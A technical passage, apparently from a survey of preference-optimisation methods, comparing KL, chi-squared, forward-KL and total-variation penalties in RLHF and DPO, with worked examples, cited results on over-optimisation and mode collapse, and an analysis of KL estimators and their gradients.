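Suppose someone fits a reward to responses sampled from the reference. Its average squared error on such responses is $\varepsilon^2$. The error that matters is the one on the trained policy's responses, and reweighting the average and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it:

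$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[|\text{error}|\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,|\text{error}|\right]\le\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi}},\qquad C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right].$$

The coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ equals $1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where Huang and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence as half the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}-1)^2$ under the reference policy. A chi-squared penalty therefore acts directly on the quantity that governs how far one can trust the reward.

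In the three-response example, suppose the fitted reward is exact for the first two responses and wrong by 1 for the third. The third response is so rare under the reference that $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The KL optimum at β = 1 has $C^\pi=1.4$, so the average reward error under that policy is at most 0.12. The optimum at β = 0.2 has $C^\pi=88$, which raises the bound to 0.94. The actual average error is also 0.94, because this policy gives the third response with probability 0.94.

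KL can be small even when such a risk is large. For example, suppose a policy gives 1% of its probability to a response that has a reference probability of one in a million, and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its reverse KL is only about 0.08 nats, but its coverage coefficient is about 101.

To turn this into a training method, Huang and colleagues need a version of the DPO trick for other divergences. They take it from Wang and colleagues (2023). If a divergence is the reference's average of $f(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a convex function $f$, the reward at the optimum is $\beta f'(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels between two responses as before. For reverse KL, $f'$ is the logarithm plus a constant, and the result is DPO. Plain chi-squared does not qualify, because its optimum can give some responses a probability of exactly zero,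 and the formula breaks down there. Adding a KL term prevents this. With $z$ for the probability ratio, the change to the DPO loss is to replace

$$\log z\quad\text{with}\quad z+\log z,$$

and to clip the resulting difference between the two responses at twice the largest possible reward. They call the method χPO.

The difference is largest for large ratios. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the KL optimum can multiply a response's reference probability by as much as $\exp(R/\beta)$, while the mixed penalty limits the multiplier to roughly $1+R/\beta$. At β = 0.2, the mixed penalty's optimum gives the three responses probabilities of about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, with a coverage coefficient of 2.3. A smaller β would raise the probability of the third response, but the multiplier would grow in proportion to $1/\beta$ rather than exponentially.

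The main theorem bounds how far the learned policy's true reward can fall below that of any other policy $\pi'$. With a suitable choice of β, the shortfall is at most of order $\sqrt{C^{\pi'}/n}$ for $n$ pairs, ignoring constants and a logarithmic term for the size of the policy class. Given enough pairs, χPO therefore earns almost as much reward as any policy that the data cover well, or more. The comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy in the whole class, even when the data cover a good policy well.

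They illustrate this with four actions. One safe action has a true reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of 0.5. Two rare actions have reference probabilities of $1/(2n)$ each and true rewards of 1 and 0. The fourth action has a reward of 0. With constant probability, neither rare action appears in the data, so the data can't distinguish the correct reward function from one that swaps the rare actions' rewards. They assume that the method picks the swapped one. With $n=10$ and β = 0.2, the closed-form DPO policy gives the worthless rare action a probability of 0.53 and earns 0.22, less than the reference's 0.30. The χPO policy gives that action 0.15, raises the safe action to 0.70 and earns 0.37.

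Raising β to 0.5 increases DPO's reward to 0.33, but DPO has a more serious problem as the dataset size $n$ grows. To avoid over-optimisation in this example, it needs a β above $1/(2\log n)$. This bound shrinks so slowly that the policy stays close to the reference even when there is enough data to justify moving further from it. The suitable β for χPO shrinks faster, as $1/\sqrt n$.

Huang and colleagues also tested both methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using a one-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o judged the results. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won against a baseline, averaged over three runs.

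| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO and χPO did not differ significantly at the usual setting for DPO, one pass with β = 0.05. Longer training and weaker regularisation hurt DPO far more than χPO, though χPO still lost eight points with four passes at β = 0.05. At the same β, χPO also stayed much closer to the reference policy in KL divergence. The experiment covers one task and one small model, and the paper calls it preliminary.

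The theory assumes that the policy class contains the optimum and that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve the same kind of guarantee for preferences that do not fit any single reward scale. The best β also depends on quantities that nobody can compute from the data. For long responses, the ratio $z$ can quickly become very large. If each of 100 tokens becomes 10% more likely, the response becomes about 13,800 times more likely. A pair beyond the clipping limit contributes no gradient.

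Several groups proposed a simpler fix, which adds a supervised term to DPO to raise the probability of responses from the data. This fix does not give the same protection. Its guarantees require a convexity condition that language models do not satisfy, and it fails on a version of the four-action problem.

### Training on fresh samples

The other way to close the gap is to collect new responses from the policy during training. Online DPO does this with the same loss. It samples two responses from the current policy, a reward model or a person picks the better one, and the pair goes into the next update. In the earlier example, the third response appears in about 2% of pairs sampled from the reference but in 99.7% of pairs sampled from the drifted policy Q, so a judge would see it almost at once.

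In *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) report that in several comparisons from 2024, offline methods were much cheaper to run than online ones but generally improved a model less. Huang and colleagues also accept that online feedback reduces over-optimisation, and justify their offline method by the cost of collecting that feedback.

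The two settings also require different gradients. In a small tabular experiment, Tang and colleagues applied the usual policy gradient with a KL penalty to responses sampled from the reference policy, and the trained policy did not converge to $\pi^*$. The gradient of expected reward is an average over the policy's own samples, so averaging over samples from another policy gives a gradient that points in a different direction.

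They avoid the problem with a property of the optimum. Rearranged once more, the closed form implies that

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

is the same number for every response to a given prompt. Their algorithm, AGRO, minimises the variance of this quantity across sampled responses. The samples may come from any policy that gives some probability to every response the reference can produce, and the minimum is still $\pi^*$. With two responses, the loss is proportional to the squared gap between their difference in reward and β times their difference in log ratio. Unlike the DPO loss, it has a finite target for each pair, although it needs numerical rewards and not just a record of which response someone preferred. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, AGRO outperformed the baselines with both kinds of data.

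Correcting the gradient does not make up for missing data. If the samples contain only the first two of the three responses, policies P and Q both bring the variance to zero. The guarantee for off-policy data requires every response to have some chance of being sampled, but a finite dataset may still omit some of them.

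## Choosing a divergence

Huang and colleagues made preference optimisation more robust by adding a chi-squared term to the KL divergence. Both terms belong to a family called the f-divergences, which compare two policies only through the ratio $z(y)=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Any convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ gives a member of the family:

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f\left(z(y)\right).$$

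Reverse KL uses $f(z)=z\log z$, forward KL uses $-\log z$, total variation uses $\tfrac12|z-1|$, and chi-squared, with the scaling of the previous section, uses $\tfrac12(z-1)^2$. All four divergences are zero when the policies agree, but they penalize the same departure by very different amounts.

### What a rare departure costs

Suppose training changes the probability of one response and multiplies the probabilities of all the others by the same factor. The table gives the divergence for four such changes.

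| Change in the response's probability | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Total variation | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million to 1% | 0.082 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 50 |
| One in a trillion to 1% | 0.220 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 50 million |
| 0 to 1% | infinite | 0.010 | 0.010 | infinite |
| 1% to 0 | 0.010 | infinite | 0.010 | 0.005 |

Reverse KL grows with the logarithm of a response's rarity under the reference, and chi-squared grows in proportion to that rarity. Forward KL and total variation barely depend on it. If the policy puts any probability outside the reference's support, the set of responses that the reference sometimes gives, reverse KL and chi-squared are therefore infinite, while forward KL and total variation can stay finite. Forward KL becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response in that support.

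A language model gives every token some positive probability, so exact zeros are rare in practice, but the contrast between reverse KL and total variation also holds for very small probabilities. For example, a policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of $10^{-40}$ has a reverse KL of 92 nats and a total variation of 1.

A developer who fears that the model will learn to produce strange text with a high score needs a divergence that heavily penalizes the cases in the first three rows. If the concern is that the model will lose abilities, the divergence should heavily penalize the case in the last row. None of the four divergences does both, but the sum of reverse and forward KL does.

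### The optimum under each penalty

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective. For a smooth $f$, this yields the relation behind χPO, which holds for every response that the policy still gives:

$$f'\left(z(y)\right)=\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta},$$

with $\lambda$ set so that the probabilities add up to 1. For reverse KL, this leads back to the exponential formula of the previous section. For forward KL, $f'(z)=-1/z$, and for chi-squared, $f'(z)=z-1$. The optimal policies are

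$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\lambda-r(x,y)},\qquad \pi_{\chi^2}(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\left(0,\,1+\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right).$$

In the forward-KL formula, $\lambda$ must exceed the highest reward, and one usually has to find it numerically.

Total variation has a kink at $z=1$ and is straight elsewhere, so its derivative cannot be inverted, but the optimal policy can be found directly. Starting from the reference, moving probability $m$ from one response to another raises the penalty by $\beta m$ and the expected reward by $m$ times the difference in their rewards. The penalty is the same for every destination, so any probability that moves should go to the response with the highest reward. The optimal policy therefore moves all probability away from responses whose reward is more than $\beta$ below the highest, and leaves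 the rest where it was under the reference.

The next table applies the formulas to the three responses from the previous section, with reference probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| Penalty | β | First response | Second | Third | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.32 |
| Reverse KL | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 1.94 |
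| Forward KL | 1 | 0.445 | 0.088 | 0.467 | 1.02 |
| Forward KL | 0.2 | 0.090 | 0.018 | 0.892 | 1.80 |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 0.801 | 0.170 | 0.029 | 0.23 |
| Chi-squared | 0.2 | 0.405 | 0.490 | 0.105 | 0.70 |
| Total variation | 1.5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.91 |
| Total variation | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |

With β above 2, the total variation penalty leaves the reference policy unchanged. At β = 1.5, the first response, whose reward is 2 below the best, loses all its probability, while the second, only 1 below, keeps its 0.09. The chi-squared penalty shifts probability gradually at first as β falls, but it drops the first response once β reaches 0.11 and puts all probability on the third at β = 0.01. Reverse and forward KL never reduce a response's probability to zero if the reference gives it positive probability.

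We now add a fourth response, a string of gibberish that the reference never produces but a faulty reward model scores at 5. At β = 1, the reverse-KL and chi-squared optima never produce it, the total variation optimum always does, and the forward-KL optimum does 79% of the time. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derived the condition for the forward-KL result in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. When the response with the highest reward is outside the reference's support, it gets any probability that the formula leaves over at $\lambda=5$. Keeping the gibberish out would take a β of about 4.9 under forward KL and 5 under total variation.

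Forward KL is nearly as permissive towards responses that are merely rare. Suppose the reference gives a response once in a million tries, all other responses score equally, and β is half that response's reward advantage over them. The forward-KL optimum gives the response about half the time, compared with seven times in a million for the reverse-KL optimum.

The results above use total variation between distributions over whole responses. Total variation does not add up over a trajectory, so penalizing it at each token gives a different objective with a different optimum. Suppose the first response begins with token A, and the other two begin with B and split at the next token. At β = 1.5, the whole-response penalty gives the three responses probabilities of 0, 0.09 and 0.91, as above. With the per-token penalty, the policy stays at the reference, because moving probability from the first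 response to the third requires departing from the reference at two tokens, and both departures are penalized. After B, the third response is better than the second by only 1, which is below 1.5, so the policy keeps the reference probabilities there and the expected reward after B is 1.1. At the first token, B is therefore better than A by only 1.1, which is also below 1.5.

### Does reverse KL seek one mode?

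Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering, where a mode is a peak of a distribution. These terms come from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one, for example a single bell curve to a target with two separate peaks. Reverse KL averages over samples from the fitted curve, so it penalizes the curve for covering the empty region between the peaks, and the best fit sits on one of them. Forward KL averages over samples from the target, so the best fit stretches across both peaks.

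Penalised fine-tuning differs in two ways. A language model can represent distributions with many peaks, and GX-Chen and colleagues show in a small simulation that minimising either the forward or the reverse KL recovers a two-peaked target when the fitted distribution is flexible enough. The more fundamental difference is that the objective also includes a reward, so the optimum is a compromise between high reward and closeness to the reference, not a fit to the reference.

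The same β has a different effect under each divergence, so a fair comparison on the three responses tunes β for each divergence until the expected rewards match. At an expected reward of 1.02, the optima are as follows.

| Penalty | β | First response | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Forward KL | 1 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Chi-squared | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.16 |

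The penalty usually called mode-seeking spreads probability the most evenly of the three. Other rewards and reference probabilities would give other rankings, but this case shows that the textbook rule does not always hold in this setting.

As the previous section showed, maximising the objective with a reverse-KL penalty is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL to $\pi^*$. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that maximising it with a forward-KL penalty is not, in general, equivalent to minimising the forward KL to any fixed target, because the two gradients would match only if the target changed with the policy during training. The exception is when the reward is constant, which will matter for the experiments on solved problems below.

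Forward KL does not prevent concentration either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a bound for a model that chooses among several solution strategies. If the best strategy earns at least $\Delta$ more than any other, then

$$1-\pi(\text{best})\ \le\ \frac{\beta\left(1-\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{best})\right)}{\Delta}.$$

Under forward KL, the share left for everything else shrinks in proportion to β, whereas under reverse KL it shrinks exponentially in $1/\beta$. At β = 0.2, the forward-KL optimum still gives the first of the three responses 9% of the time, against 0.4% under reverse KL. But that response has the lowest reward, so preserving it rarely provides the kind of variety a developer wants.

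The case for forward KL is stronger when the policy is compared with a target other than the reference itself. If a checker scores each answer 0 or 1, a natural target is the reference restricted to its correct answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reverse KL to this target cannot be used directly, because it is infinite for any policy that ever gives a wrong answer. The forward KL from the target to the policy is finite and favors policies that cover the correct answers. The same paper attributes mode collapse to reverse KL when the policy cannot represent the target (misspecification), which is also the condition under which the textbook rule holds.

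### Equal rewards and small differences

GX-Chen and colleagues trace diversity loss to the optimal policy itself rather than to the direction of the KL. Under reverse KL, answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference, as the previous section noted. A 15-to-1 preference for one correct method over another therefore remains in the optimal policy at any β.

The condition on $f'$ above shows that this is not peculiar to KL. Whenever $f'$ is strictly increasing, $z$ depends on the response only through its reward, so two equally good responses have their probabilities multiplied by the same number. With rewards of 0 and 1, there are only two multipliers, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. Reverse KL, forward KL and chi-squared therefore have identical optimal policies on a given prompt once β is tuned to give the same success rate. (Total variation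 is indifferent about how to divide the moved probability among equally good answers.)

A small β magnifies slight differences in reward. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy but differ in reward by 0.1, with a β of 0.001, a value they describe as common. The better response becomes about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other under reverse KL. It would be 200 times as likely under forward KL, which still gives it 99.5% of their combined probability.

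Between these cases, β determines which of two good responses dominates. In one of their simulations, a policy over 100 tokens could get a reward of 0.75 for a common response or 1.0 for a rarer one. The log probabilities under the reference were −4.05 and −5.95, respectively, so the formula predicts that the dominant response changes at $\beta=0.25/1.90$, or about 0.13. Trained policies gave more probability to the common response at β = 0.15 and to the rare one at β = 0.10.

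*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) claims in its published abstract that equal verifiable rewards tend to produce a target distribution concentrated on one region. This depends on the reference policy, because if the reference spreads probability evenly over the correct answers, the optimum does too. The claim fits the paper's definition of a multimodal solution, in which all high-reward responses have high probability. Under that definition, a policy that keeps a rare correct answer rare counts as a failure.

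In a deliberately simple language-model test, they asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model giving only one of the two answers. In most runs that answer was 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

The optimum does not fully explain this result. It would keep the original odds between 1 and 2, and it gives no reason for any run to settle on 2. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an account of the path that training takes. In their model, a policy chooses among outcomes and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. The log odds between outcomes $i$ and $j$ then change at the rate

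$$p_iA_i-p_jA_j,$$

where $p$ is an outcome's current probability and $A$ its advantage. Two correct answers have the same advantage, so the more common one pulls ahead. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.5 and two correct answers have 0.3 and 0.2, which makes the odds between them 1.5 to 1. Solving the equations gives odds of 4.8 to 1 by the time the wrong answer is down to 1%, and 12.8 to 1 when it is down to 0.1%.

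Sinha and colleagues conclude that maximizing expected reward causes the collapse and that the KL penalty only opposes it. The two accounts are compatible. The optimum has odds of 1.5 to 1 under a reverse-KL penalty of any strength, but a weak penalty pulls the policy back slowly, so a training run may end long before the policy reaches that optimum.

### Changing the reward instead

Both groups propose to leave the divergence alone and rescale the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues call their method mode anchored reward augmentation, or MARA. It sets a threshold for a good response and picks as an anchor the good response $y_0$ that the reference finds most likely. Every good response $y$ then receives the reward

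$$\bar r(y)=r(y_0)+\beta\left(\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right).$$

In the exponential formula, the extra term cancels the reference probability of $y$, so all good responses become equally likely. With a threshold of 1 and β = 0.2, the three responses would have probabilities of 0.03, 0.48 and 0.48. The change to the reward can be tiny. At β = 0.001, a bonus of 0.002 makes up for reference odds of 9 to 1.

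On the integer task, many MARA runs with both reverse and forward KL learned to give 1 and 2 about equally often, with no loss of correctness. A second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended requests against one learned reward model and scored it with another. RLOO, the ordinary reinforcement learning method that MARA modified here, scored 1.28 on the second reward model. MARA scored 1.45 with reverse KL and 1.60 with forward KL, with standard errors of about 0.1. The number of distinct answers among ten samples was 3.9 for RLOO, 4.1 for MARA with reverse KL and 4.6 for MARA with forward KL. The standard errors for these counts were about 0.25, so only the forward-KL gain is large by comparison. MARA showed no improvement over RLOO on a diversity measure based on the meaning of the texts.

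In the third experiment, a model that designs drug molecules had 10,000 evaluations to find good candidates. On one of two tasks, MARA found an average of 6,834 distinct molecules above a reward threshold of 0.80, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. This advantage depended on the settings. On the other task, with a different regularisation setting, MARA found 5,353 and the standard method found 5,544.

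MARA removes some of the penalty's protection. For a good response, it in effect replaces the response's reference probability with the anchor's, so the penalty is no longer larger for rare responses than for common ones. This is harmless with a reliable checker. But if a learned reward model overrates a gibberish response, MARA raises that response's probability to match that of the best ordinary answer.

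Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the frequency of its outcome among the responses sampled for the prompt. Without a penalty, the probabilities then settle in proportion to reward, at 0, 1/3 and 2/3 for the three responses. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, the method reduced the distance to the reward-proportional distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The method requires a program that can recognise when two outcomes are the same, which is easier for grid positions than for essays.

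### Forward KL on problems already solved

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Choice of Divergence*. They attribute much of the diversity loss in RLVR to reverse KL and recommend forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two policies from their midpoint. Their main measure is Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. RLVR often raises Pass@1 but lowers Pass@k for large $k$.

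Li and colleagues first sample eight answers to each training problem from the initial model. They put a problem in a solved set, along with a correct answer, if the model solves it at least six times (for Llama-3.1-8B) or seven times (for Qwen2.5-Math-7B). Training then uses only the reward on the remaining problems and only the divergence term on the solved ones, where it keeps the policy close to the reference on the stored answers. With forward KL, this term amounts to supervised training on the model's own earlier correct answers, which they compare to rehearsal.

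The table shows results for Llama after training on BIRD, a set of database questions that the model answers by writing SQL queries. Spider is another SQL benchmark. The last column measures forgetting by averaging Pass@k over six mathematics benchmarks, with $k$ between 8 and 64. GRPO and DAPO, two common RLVR algorithms, ran without a penalty.

| Training | BIRD, one attempt | BIRD, Pass@16 | Spider, one attempt | Spider, Pass@16 | Mathematics |
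|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL on all problems | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL on solved problems | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon on solved problems | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On BIRD, the training task, reverse and forward KL score about the same, and every trained model scores below the initial one at 16 attempts. Forward KL does better on other tasks, scoring five points higher than reverse KL on Spider at 16 attempts and more than twelve points higher in mathematics, where the model trained with reverse KL does worse than the models trained with no penalty.

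Training on mathematics gave smaller differences. For Llama, average Pass@k fell from 55.1 to 49.6 with reverse KL and to 54.4 with forward KL. For Qwen, it rose from 65.4 to 68.0 with reverse KL, to 70.4 with forward KL and to 70.7 with Jensen–Shannon. GRPO and DAPO, which had no penalty, reached 67.7 and 68.0 on Qwen, so reverse KL did no harm there. Qwen's average accuracy on single attempts rose from 22.3 to between 40.6 and 42.3 with every method.

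In a further experiment, Li and colleagues prepared a model that wrote SQL solutions in five styles, then sampled 32 answers per question after training. With reverse KL, most answers were in a single style, while forward KL preserved much more of the mixture.

These results do not isolate the effect of the divergence. The reverse-KL runs applied the penalty to every problem, using fresh samples that might be wrong, while the other runs applied it only to solved problems, using stored correct answers. No run applied a reverse-KL penalty to the solved problems alone. One ablation comes closer to a fair comparison by applying the reward and the Jensen–Shannon term to all problems. Pass@16 rose to 76.6 on BIRD and 90.3 on Spider, well above reverse KL, but single-attempt accuracy on BIRD fell to 57.4, below plain GRPO. Removing the split therefore preserves the gain in coverage but not the gain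 in accuracy. Even in this ablation, the penalty used stored correct answers and a coefficient of 0.2, compared with 0.01 for reverse KL.

### How far the two papers disagree

Li and colleagues blame the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL, while GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction of the KL matters less than β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. They disagree mostly because their settings differ. GX-Chen and colleagues analyse a reward and a penalty that act on the same prompt. In Li's method, the solved problems carry no reward, so the reward on them is constant. This is the exception in GX-Chen's proof, where training does minimise a forward KL to a fixed target. Rehearsal on solved problems can therefore preserve abilities without contradicting GX-Chen's results.

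Pass@k also doesn't measure variety, since a model that solves every problem by the same method has perfect Pass@k. On a training prompt with rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy never has a lower success rate than the reference, because the reference would otherwise score better on the objective. Its Pass@k therefore cannot be lower either, and this holds for any f-divergence. The declines that Li and colleagues measured on test problems must therefore have a cause other than the optimum itself, such as unfinished training or updates on one problem that damage the answers to another. A formula that treats each prompt separately cannot account for the second of these, but stored examples of old successes address it directly.

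The explanation is still disputed. GX-Chen's theory does not predict that Llama would do worse at mathematics with reverse KL than with no penalty, and the mode-seeking account does not predict that Qwen would be unaffected.

### Theory for the whole family, and the gap at total variation

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, study systems that collect preferences while they learn. Their analysis covers divergences for which $f'$ has an inverse and is undefined at zero. These include both directions of KL, Jensen–Shannon and the mixture of KL with chi-squared, but not pure chi-squared or total variation.

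The first algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses that the data cover poorly. Its total shortfall on the penalised objective over $T$ rounds grows only as $\log T$. The second algorithm avoids computing that bonus and instead samples responses whose probability under the optimal policy would change most if the reward estimate were slightly wrong. Its shortfall after $T$ rounds is of order $1/T$.

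The rates are the same for every divergence covered, but the constants differ. The constants depend on the largest value of $1/(z f''(z))$, which measures how much a response's log probability changes with its reward before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. This quantity is always 1 for reverse KL. For the mixture with chi-squared, it is below 1 and shrinks as $z$ grows. For forward KL, it equals $z$, which reaches 47 for the third response in the example at β = 1. The forward-KL bound is therefore much looser, but the method is not necessarily worse. After rescaling, a small error in the third response's reward changes its log probability by 0.65 times the error under forward KL and 0.94 times the error under reverse KL.

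In simulations with ten actions and linear rewards, the chi-squared mixture and the sum of reverse and forward KL both came closer to their own optima than plain KL did. Each optimum belongs to a different objective, so the comparison concerns speed of learning and not the quality of the final policy. No language model was involved.

There is almost no direct evidence on total variation penalties toward a reference. Wu and colleagues list the divergence but exclude it from their theorems. Li and colleagues use it in a proof, where Pinsker-type inequalities convert other divergences into total variation, but they train no model with it. GX-Chen and colleagues do not consider it. The case for or against such a penalty therefore rests on the mathematics of its optimum. The penalty never exceeds β for a whole response, creates an abrupt threshold instead of a gradual trade-off, and does not further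 penalize responses that the reference would never give.

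## Estimating the penalty and its gradient from samples

The optimal policies in the previous section assume that training can use the exact KL divergence. Computing it for a language model is infeasible because, like $Z(x)$, it is a sum over every possible response. Training code instead estimates the penalty from the few responses it samples for each prompt. The choice of formula matters because some common implementations apply a different penalty from the one in the objective, and one plausible combination pushes the policy away from the reference.

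### What can be computed exactly

A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so the exact KL at a single prefix is a sum of perhaps 50,000 terms, which is short enough to compute. By the chain rule, adding up these exact values along responses sampled from the policy gives an unbiased estimate of the trajectory KL in which only the prefixes are random. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) proposed an estimator of this kind in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*. It uses Rao–Blackwellisation, which replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known. This never increases the variance, and here it also rules out negative estimates.

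Computing the penalty exactly takes a lot of memory, because a 4,096-token response requires about 205 million probabilities from each of the two models. Most training code therefore keeps only the log probability of each token the policy sampled, and estimates the penalty from these.

### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three formulas that need nothing more. Write $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$ for the reference's probability of the sampled token divided by the policy's. Then

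$$K_1=-\log u,\qquad K_2=\tfrac12(\log u)^2,\qquad K_3=u-1-\log u.$$

K1 is the log ratio, and its average over the policy's samples is the reverse KL by definition. It is noisy because single log ratios can be negative, although their average cannot. K2 is never negative, but it is biased. Schulman showed that its average is an f-divergence that agrees with KL to second order when the policies are close, so the bias is small in that case.

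K3 adds $u-1$ to K1. This leaves the expected value unchanged, because $u$ averages 1 over the policy's samples as long as the policy gives some probability to every output the reference can produce. The added term tends to cancel K1's fluctuations, and K3 is never negative because $\log u\le u-1$. Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions with the same variance and different means. The table gives the bias and standard deviation for a single sample as multiples of the true KL.

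| Estimator | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Standard deviation | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| K2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| K3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

K3's low variance depends on $u$ staying moderate, although on these figures K3 seems to be the best choice in every respect, and Schulman said the same when comparing it with K2. The two-action policy from the first section illustrates this dependence when the reference picks each action half the time and the policy picks the first action with probability 0.6 or 0.99.

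| Estimator | Mean at 0.6 | Standard deviation | Mean at 0.99 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.0201 | 0.199 | 0.637 | 0.46 |
| K2 | 0.0199 | 0.004 | 0.307 | 0.74 |
| K3 | 0.0201 | 0.005 | 0.637 | 4.47 |

K3 is far more precise than K1 when the policy gives the first action a probability of 0.6, but almost ten times as noisy when that probability is 0.99. In the second case, the other action has a probability of 0.01 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference, so $u$ is 50, and the roughly one sample in a hundred that contains this action has a K3 of 45. K2's average at 0.99 is about half the true value.

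The variance of K3 also depends on whether the code applies the formula to each token or to the whole response. Over 100 steps at 0.6, the true KL is 2.01 nats. Summing K3 over the tokens gives a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 1.99 for K1. If $u$ is instead the ratio for the entire response, the standard deviation of K3 is 7.4, because the ratios multiply. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) addresses this problem in models that fill in a text in several passes, for which only an approximate score for the whole response is available. It uses K2 instead, which has no exponential, and reports that stable learning depended on this choice in a test on Sudoku puzzles.

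### Two parts of the gradient

A low-variance estimate of the penalty is useful for monitoring a run, but training requires the gradient, which describes how the penalty changes with the policy's parameters. Differentiating an unbiased estimate of the penalty does not always give an unbiased estimate of its gradient.

Let $k(a)$ be any of the three formulas, and take one state at first. The average of $k$ depends on the parameters twice over, through how often the policy samples each action and through the number $k$ assigns to it. The product rule, together with $\nabla\pi=\pi\nabla\log\pi$, gives

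$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[k(a)]=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[k(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\nabla k(a)\right].$$

Subtracting the estimate from the reward gives only the first term, because policy gradient methods treat the reward as a fixed number and multiply it by $\nabla\log\pi$. Ziegler and colleagues used K1 this way. Adding the estimate to the loss gives only the second term, because automatic differentiation differentiates the formula for the tokens already sampled and ignores how the policy affected which tokens were sampled. GRPO (Shao et al., 2024) popularized using K3 in the loss.

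For K1, $\nabla k$ is $\nabla\log\pi$, which averages to zero because the probabilities sum to 1. The first term is therefore the whole gradient. Using K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, while using it in the loss only adds noise and doesn't pull the policy towards the reference.

For K3, $\nabla k=(1-u)\nabla\log\pi$. Averaging $u\nabla\log\pi$ over the policy is the same as averaging $\nabla\log\pi$ over the reference, so the second term is

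$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\nabla K_3\right]=-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]=\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)(s).$$

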